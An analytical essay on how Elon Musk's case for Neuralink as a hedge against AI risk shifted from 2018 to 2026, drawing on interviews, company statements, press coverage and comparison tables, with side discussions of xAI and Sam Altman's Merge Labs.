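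Employees also told the audience what excited them about the device. In the partial transcript from Utopia Fest, the mechanical engineer Robin Young mentioned anxiety and depression, then imagined rock climbing without fear. Musk suggested keeping "a little bit of fear". MacDougall saw an opportunity to limit human suffering. Reporters attributed the AI argument to Musk personally. Gulf News' *Elon Musk unveils brain computer implanted in pigs* (2020), for example, described the end goal, "at least for Musk", as helping people keep pace with AI.

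### Did the stress move from catastrophe to keeping up?

| Occasion | AI danger named | What the interface would do | Medical use offered | Share of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan, September 2018 | AI beyond human control; AI as a weapon | Stop AI from separating from people | None in the passage on Neuralink | Neuralink about a thirtieth of the transcript |
| Axios, November 2018 | People pushed aside; monopoly; drones and propaganda | Spread intelligence widely | Spinal injury, memory loss | AI most of the written account, medicine a few lines |
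| Launch, July 2019 | Being left behind; existential threat | Give people the option of merging | Paralysis, then other brain disorders | AI in Musk's remarks; much of the three hours technical |
| Fridman, November 2019 | Instability after superintelligence | Reduce existential risk | Memory loss, schizophrenia, stroke, spinal injury | A few minutes each out of about 36 |
| Rogan, May 2020 | Being left behind; AI "decoupled from human will" | Let people go along for the ride | Sight, movement, epilepsy, stroke, memory | About ten minutes on AI, eight on medicine |
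| Post, July 2020 | AI that people can't beat | Let people join it | None | The whole post, apart from a date |
| Pig demonstration, August 2020 | Falling behind AI, in press accounts | Help people keep pace | Brain and spine problems | Medicine the device's stated main objective |

Musk's emphasis shifted between 2018 and 2020, but not steadily. In 2018 he talked mostly about AI beyond human control and about who would own it. In July 2019 and May 2020 he gave more weight to humans being left behind. But in the Fridman interview, four months after the launch, he again described the interface as a way to reduce existential risk.

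Musk's argument that AI would leave people behind was also one of his oldest. In 2016, before Neuralink existed, he had compared people under a benign AI to house cats. By saying that people would fall behind *even* under a benign AI, he implied that they would be worse off under a hostile one. He could use this argument with listeners who did not expect a catastrophe, without giving up his claim that one was possible.

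Musk gave medicine more prominence between 2018 and 2020. He didn't mention it when discussing Neuralink in September 2018, treated it as secondary in the Axios interview two months later, and put it first in both the Fridman interview and the second Rogan interview. By August 2020 it was the device's stated objective. Musk had told Wait But Why in 2017 that the first product would treat brain injuries, so the plan hadn't changed, but by 2020 he had an implant to show and wanted to try it in patients.

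His audience probably also affected how he presented the argument. Engineers considering a job and regulators considering a trial both needed to hear about patients, while his Twitter followers got the AI argument without any mention of patients. Interviewers' questions shaped his answers as well. Rogan asked in 2018 whether AI would replace people and in 2020 how the operation would work. Seven occasions are too few to separate these influences from a change in what Musk believed.

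### What experts and the press made of it

Neuroscientists evaluated the engineering and mostly did not discuss the AI argument. Neurotech Reports' *Responding to Elon* (2019) collected reactions to the launch. Dan Chao, a former executive at NeuroPace, called it one of the most impressive and visionary neuroscience presentations he had seen. Robert Gaunt and Jennifer Collinger of the University of Pittsburgh agreed that the field needed more electrodes and longer-lasting devices, but warned that better hardware would not be enough without more brain research.

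Phil Kennedy, who had built brain implants for decades, compared Musk to a bull in a china shop and accused him of claiming without evidence that the device would last. He also doubted that anyone needed thousands of signals, since he had decoded speech sounds from as few as 23 neurons. If he was right, much of the case for Neuralink's high electrode counts would depend on nonmedical uses, such as the symbiosis with AI that Musk proposed.

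Reactions to the pig demonstration were similar. Graeme Moffat, a neuroscience researcher at the University of Toronto, saw "order of magnitude leaps" in the chip's size, portability and power management, according to Lincoln Daily News' *'Three little pigs'*. The NESS's *Elon Musk Unveils Neuralink Pig* (2020) found nothing new in the individual parts, but credited Musk with combining state-of-the-art technology in a device meant for sale. Morris (2020), in *Neurologists aren't so sure about Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant startup*, described the reviews as mixed.

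Journalists usually reported the AI argument as Musk's own opinion and then moved on to the hardware. SiliconANGLE referred to his "somewhat distant scenarios" before describing the planned trials. The Economist teased him for presenting himself as the saviour of the human race, but thought it plausible that human brains would one day directly control some machines. That is a much smaller claim than Musk's. Patients had already controlled machines by thought, and doing so does not require the machine to be more intelligent than its user or to feel like part of them.

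*Wiring the Brain for AI*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, was one of the few commentaries to question Musk's reasoning directly. It welcomed the prospect of helping paralysed people but considered it unproven that healthy people need a faster connection. The demonstrations of the threads and the pig showed that Neuralink could put electrodes into a brain and record from them, but they could not have settled that question, because no healthy person had tried using an implant to think alongside an AI.

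## How has the AI argument been used since 2021?

From 2021 Neuralink had results to announce, first in monkeys and then in patients, and Musk could do so without explaining why he had founded the company. He mostly left AI out of these announcements but returned to it in longer talks and interviews, where he had time to discuss the implants' ultimate purpose.

### A monkey, a stage event and a first patient

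On 8 April 2021 Neuralink released a video of Pager, a macaque with an implant on each side of his brain. Pager first moved a cursor with a joystick while a computer matched his brain signals to the movements. The engineers then disconnected the joystick, and he played the video game *Pong* by thought, for sips of banana smoothie. In 2002 another research group had shown a monkey moving a cursor with brain signals, so Neuralink's advance was to make the implant wireless and add electrodes.

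Musk promised on Twitter that Neuralink's first product would let a paralysed person use a smartphone by thought faster than other people could with their thumbs. He had complained about slow thumbs in 2017 to explain why people would lose touch with AI, but now he used the same comparison to describe a benefit for patients.

Musk returned to the AI argument on 30 November 2022, at a public event that Neuralink held partly to recruit staff. He asked how humanity could reduce the risk from a digital superintelligence, and how people could take part in the future even if it turned out to be benevolent. He said bandwidth was the main limit in both cases, and repeated his claim that people with phones are already cyborgs. His colleagues then talked at length about surgery, electronics and animal tests. The two medical goals were to restore sight and to let people with spinal injuries move again.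 Musk expected the first human implant in about six months, but it took fourteen.

Surgeons in Phoenix gave Noland Arbaugh that implant on 28 January 2024, and Musk announced it the next day. He called the product Telepathy and said the first users would be people who had lost the use of their limbs. He asked his followers to imagine Stephen Hawking communicating faster than a speed typist or an auctioneer. In 2001, Hawking had proposed connecting brains to computers as a defence against AI, but Musk mentioned him only as an example of a patient.

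Arbaugh's own reasons for joining the trial had little to do with superintelligence. Vance writes that Arbaugh had not heard of Neuralink until a friend phoned to tell him about the trial. Arbaugh wanted to play video games again, to help other disabled people by taking part in research, and to become a cyborg, an idea he loved. Vance also describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain" and connects him with the Merge, Silicon Valley's term for human and artificial intelligence becoming one. The implant uses machine learning to turn brain signals into cursor movements but plays no part in his thinking, so these descriptions overstate what it does.

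### Why Musk compares people to trees

Musk gave his fullest recent account of the argument to Lex Fridman in August 2024. Fridman also interviewed Arbaugh and three Neuralink employees, including Seo and MacDougall, for the same episode. By then a second patient had received an implant.

Musk's plan started with medicine, but he quickly moved beyond it. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to give people with damaged neurons a faster "communication data rate" than healthy people have. "While we're in there, why not?" he said. "Let's give people superpowers." Blindsight, the implant meant to restore sight, might eventually let people see ultraviolet or infrared light. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he says faster communication could also link two people if both wanted a Neuralink.

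Musk still described the company's long-term aim as symbiosis with AI. According to muskwiki, a fan-made collection of his statements, he put human output at under one bit per second, averaged over a day. That is plausible, because one bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or about 17,000 words at one bit per character, which is roughly what a talkative person says. He argued that for a fast AI, dealing with such a slow creature would be like talking to a tree.

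Musk illustrated how little people express by describing someone looking at a plant: "I'd really like to make that plant happy, but it's not saying a lot." PC Gamer, which quotes the remark, objected that the human brain is far too sophisticated to compare with a plant, but the comparison is about output and doesn't require people to be stupid. Musk thought an interface might raise that output by three to six orders of magnitude or more. An increase of six orders of magnitude would take a person from 10 bits per second to 10 million.

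According to muskwiki, Musk concluded that a much higher output rate could "better align collective human will with AI". He had said something similar to Rogan in 2018, but his reasoning had changed. In 2017 he had wanted AI to become part of the person, so that it would have no separate interests. In the comparison with the plant, the AI remains separate and means well but has difficulty finding out what people want.

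This version is easier to defend because it does not depend on an AI feeling like oneself. It also covers less of the danger, because better communication would help an AI that wants people to thrive but would not change the plans of one whose goals conflict with theirs. Even the well-meaning AI could learn a lot about what people want without implants, from their behaviour, their writing and their reactions to its mistakes.

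### What Neuralink tells patients and investors

In describing its purpose, Neuralink has mentioned AI less often than Musk has. In 2017 its home page was little more than a list of jobs and a sentence about developing "ultra high bandwidth" interfaces to connect people and computers. By 2023 the company had a broader mission statement, which was to create a generalised brain interface that would restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow. The second goal could apply to healthy users, but neither version mentions AI.

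The stated aim of PRIME, the company's first human trial, is narrower still. It is to "restore autonomy to people with paralysis" by letting them operate phones and computers by thought, as quoted in *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a hostile opinion piece in Current Affairs.

Neuralink mentioned AI when it raised money. In July 2021, when it announced $205 million from investors, it said it would treat brain-related ailments first and eventually build a whole-brain interface to connect biological and artificial intelligence more closely. In June 2025, according to Current Affairs, it said the $650 million it had just raised would help it develop devices that "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence". Both times it presented the connection as desirable in itself and did not say that people needed protection from AI.

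A company that wants to sell a medical device has good reasons not to mention AI risk. Regulators judge whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use in a particular group of patients. Protection against superintelligence does not treat a medical condition, and no trial could measure it. The ethics committees that approve human research also have to weigh the risks of surgery against benefits to the participants, or knowledge the trial can realistically produce. Controlling a computer can help someone with paralysis now, however AI develops later. Mentioning a plan to merge humanity with machines might also make patients wonder whose interests the trial was serving.

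Investors are more interested in the size of the market, and everyone who uses AI would be a far larger market than the few hundred thousand patients with severe paralysis. Neuralink can therefore keep the same long-term plan and describe it only to investors. The trial material doesn't mention symbiosis, but this is only weak evidence that the company has given up on it.

Seo has described that plan as a product. At a conference in Seoul in 2025, he said a healthy person with an implant might talk to the latest AI model "at the speed of thought" and hear its answers through earphones. This would not require writing to the brain, and it is much closer to a very fast voice assistant than to a third layer of the mind. The roadmap in the company's June 2025 update included more than 25,000 electrodes per implant by 2028 and the first demonstrations of integration with AI.

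Current Affairs finds even this pointless and predicts conversations in which husband and wife wait for an AI to tell them what to say next. It also points out that Second Sight, the maker of the Argus II retinal implant, stopped supporting its product when it ran short of money, leaving more than 350 users without repairs or updates. A company that promised lifelong protection from AI would have to support its implants for as long as its customers lived.

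### Musk's statements in 2026

At the end of 2025, Musk announced that Neuralink would begin high-volume production and move to almost fully automated surgery in 2026. In January, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) described these plans as part of an effort to help humans keep pace with superintelligent AI "that might one day go awry". This columnist's paraphrase combines two dangers that Musk has often mentioned together, being left behind and losing control.

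In June Musk himself linked Neuralink to AI. Responding to a discussion on X about how slowly people interact with tools such as Grok, his AI company's chatbot, he wrote that Neuralink was needed to overcome the very low bandwidth of human output. Jin (2026) gives the post in Russian in *Мозг 2.0*. Musk acknowledged that vision already gives people far more input than output, but thought input could also improve greatly. He said that removing both limits would strengthen the symbiosis between people and AI and make a good future for humanity more likely. The claim is modest, since he did not say that the interface would solve the control problem or that people would be doomed without it. He also did not mention any medical use. Jin adds that Musk had recently said Neuralink planned to send signals between people before the end of the year.

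In a July interview with The Economist, Musk put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. He compared the coming gap between AI and people to the gap between people and chimpanzees, and found it hard to imagine the chimpanzee in charge. He had made almost the same comparison in the 2018 Axios interview, where he then offered Neuralink as a way to democratise intelligence. This time he concluded that nobody could realistically stop AI, so it was better to keep building it and hope for abundance. He said his mood could swing between exhilaration and terror within a day.

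Neither Teslarati nor The News International mentions Neuralink in its report of the 2026 interview. In The News International's report, Musk says that all roads seem to lead to faster AI, and that one can be sad about it or "join the club". He was answering a question about competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the club was the companies building AI. When he told Rogan in 2018, "If you can't beat it, join it," he meant merging with AI.

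Two months later he returned to his original argument on Chinese television. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a short report based on the state broadcaster's finance channel, says he named biological enhancement as a promising field for the next ten years. He argued that even a friendly AI that wanted to serve people would find them too slow, and that any technology that sped up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines. He again compared people to trees. He now put the human peak at about 100 bits per second, ten times the figure he had used in Dubai, but kept his figure of a trillion for computers.

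In October Musk returned to his older comparison of humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then has nothing left to do. On 3 August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted that he hoped humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. The News International reported that in early 2026 he said flatly that humanity was just that. The summary of his October remarks in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety. It does not mention Neuralink.

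If humanity is a bootloader, it is no longer needed once the superintelligence is running. Musk had told Urban that people would be the limbic system of a larger mind, which implies that the superintelligence would go on working for them. The two views are hard to reconcile unless he thinks the first outcome is likely and the second is still worth trying for. The October remarks are also closer to the position of Larry Page, who in 2013 had accused Musk of favouring his own species, than to the position Musk took in that argument.

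On 19 October Musk predicted that extremely persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, or overwhelm them at the first attempt, and that he might be one of them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) notes that he gave no evidence. Still, the worry counts against Neuralink as a remedy, because someone who thinks an AI could overpower him with words has reason to hesitate before giving it direct access to his neurons.

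| Occasion | AI danger named | What the interface would do | Medical use offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* video, April 2021 | None | Let people use a phone by thought | Paralysis |
| Event, November 2022 | Superintelligence; being left behind | Raise bandwidth so people can take part | Sight, spinal injury |
| First implant, January 2024 | None | Control a phone or computer | Loss of limb use |
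| Fridman, August 2024 | AI unable to learn what slow people want | Align AI with collective human will; give superpowers | Neuron damage, sight |
| Company roadmap, June 2025 | None | Connect users to AI | Paralysis, sight and other brain disorders |
| January 2026, in Olson's paraphrase | Falling behind AI that may go awry | Help people keep pace | None |
| Post on X, June 2026 | A bad outcome for humanity, by implication | Strengthen symbiosis | None |
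| The Economist, July 2026 | Loss of control; extinction | Absent from the reports | None |
| Chinese television, September 2026 | Poor alignment, even with friendly AI | Speed up communication | None |
| Bootloader remarks, October 2026 | Humanity as a mere starting stage | Absent from the summary | None |

### Musk's other answers to AI risk

After he left OpenAI, Musk had no AI laboratory to pair with Neuralink. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and that July he announced xAI, a company to build such systems.

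Musk's safety argument for xAI relied on the AI's goals, where alignment researchers usually look for protection, rather than on implants. He wanted an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible, and thought it would preserve humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without. But curiosity is a weak safeguard. People find other primates interesting and still keep many of them in zoos, as Musk himself had pointed out.

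He has also proposed that laboratories review one another's models. This resembles the old hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check, except that people at rival companies would do the checking. It would require no surgery and could begin as soon as the companies agreed.

By August 2026, Musk was arguing for building AI quickly. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report by The Information on Musk's first meeting with the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Musk told them that AI would inevitably become uncontrollable, so SpaceX's AI division had to build it first. Landymore asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it afterwards. One possible answer is that the builder chooses the AI's initial values, as parents influence children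 they will not always control. According to Landymore, though, Musk did not clearly claim that his company would choose better than its rivals.

It was also unclear how committed Musk was to the race. Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, reported in May that SpaceX, which had recently acquired xAI, had made a deal with its competitor Anthropic. The deal made people wonder whether Musk was giving up on the most advanced models to rent out computing power instead. But Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that Musk agreed in October to change the AI company's name to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" by executive order.

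In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the interview almost line by line and calls Musk's ideas about alignment more confused than ever. He thinks Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs that follow them are conscious and intelligent. He also says that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk dismissed such teams as powerless and said safety was everyone's job. Mowshowitz is a severe critic who thinks Musk often says things he knows are false, but his reading of the interview fits the bootloader remarks.

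Neuralink's product now includes a chatbot from Musk's AI company, xAI. Gonzales (2026), in *Inside Elon Musk’s AI Ecosystem*, placed xAI at the centre of his businesses, with Neuralink among those around it. In November, Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, reported that Neuralink had built xAI's chatbot, Grok, into its interface. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, describes a demonstration in which a participant in VOICE, a trial for people who have lost the ability to speak, called up the Grok agent by thought and gave it a task. The participant also phoned his wife with a synthesised voice and typed in various apps without a keyboard.

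This is the nearest Neuralink has come to linking a brain with an advanced AI, and it was useful to the participant. But the AI remained a separate program carrying out an instruction, which a healthy person can give by talking to a phone.

It also puts the implant and the AI under one man's influence, since Musk owns most of Neuralink. He originally argued that giving everyone an independent system would protect against an AI monopoly. Current Affairs recalls that Grok once told users Musk was among the ten greatest minds in history. A chatbot user can dismiss such an answer, but in the merger Musk described to Urban, the user would experience it as their own opinion. The present device only reads from the brain, so Grok cannot do this, and users of ordinary apps can still choose other AI systems.

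### Altman and others on merging

Sam Altman accepted the case for merging in a December 2017 blog post. He wrote that humanity could either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He thought two species that wanted the same thing would come into conflict if only one could have it, and he wanted people and AI on the same team. His reasoning is very close to Musk's, but he defined merging more loosely. He thought it had already begun with phones and social media, and that it might eventually involve implants or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

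Altman later helped found Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that launched publicly in January 2026 with OpenAI as a major investor. It hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and specially designed molecules, which might avoid the need to insert electrodes into the brain. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's abilities and their control over their lives. As in Neuralink's funding announcements, the connection is presented as a benefit, with no mention of a danger. Altman's old post suggests that AI risk was likely among his motives, but the company does not present its technology as a defence.

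Investors take brain-computer interfaces seriously. *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) lists reported valuations of $850 million for Merge Labs, about $1 billion for Synchron, $1.5 billion for Max Hodak's company Science and $9 billion for Neuralink. But most of these companies are developing medical products, so their investors can expect a return whether or not merging with AI protects anyone.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until Neuralink or something similar can increase their intelligence, according to Olson. He is thinking about advantages for his own children, and his plan would make sense even if AI posed no danger. Musk, Altman and Wang all run, or have run, companies that build the AI they want people to merge with. Other companies would be building AI without Musk, so Current Affairs goes too far when it argues that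 his choice between merging and becoming a house cat is "entirely his own creation". But if he speeds up AI, he does shorten the time available for his own hedge.

### Faded, moved or changed?

Musk linked Neuralink to humanity's prospects in June 2026 and again in September, although the AI argument did not accompany the *Pong* video or the first implant. Press reports of a July interview in which he discussed human extinction at length do not mention Neuralink. This is weak evidence that the argument had faded, because he makes so many public statements and the reports may have left out a mention of Neuralink.

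The idea that the argument moved from the company to Musk has more support. The trial material is purely medical, and only Musk talks about the interface as a way to make AI safer. But the founding team had never said much about AI risk, so there was little to move. Seo and the funding announcements have also brought AI closer to the company's public plans than it was in the 2019 technical paper. Musk and the company are also less separate than they were in 2018, when company records listed Birchall as chief executive. Tesla's proxy statement of October 2026 lists Musk in that position.

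The change in meaning is the best documented of the three. Neuralink now presents AI as something users will want to reach quickly. When Musk discusses alignment, he mostly describes a well-meaning AI that can't find out what people want, and he offers more bandwidth as a way to improve the odds. In 2017, he had promised that users would themselves be the AI. He may still believe that, since he continues to speak of symbiosis, but since 2023 he has put much more effort into building AI than into arguing that a brain implant would make it safe.
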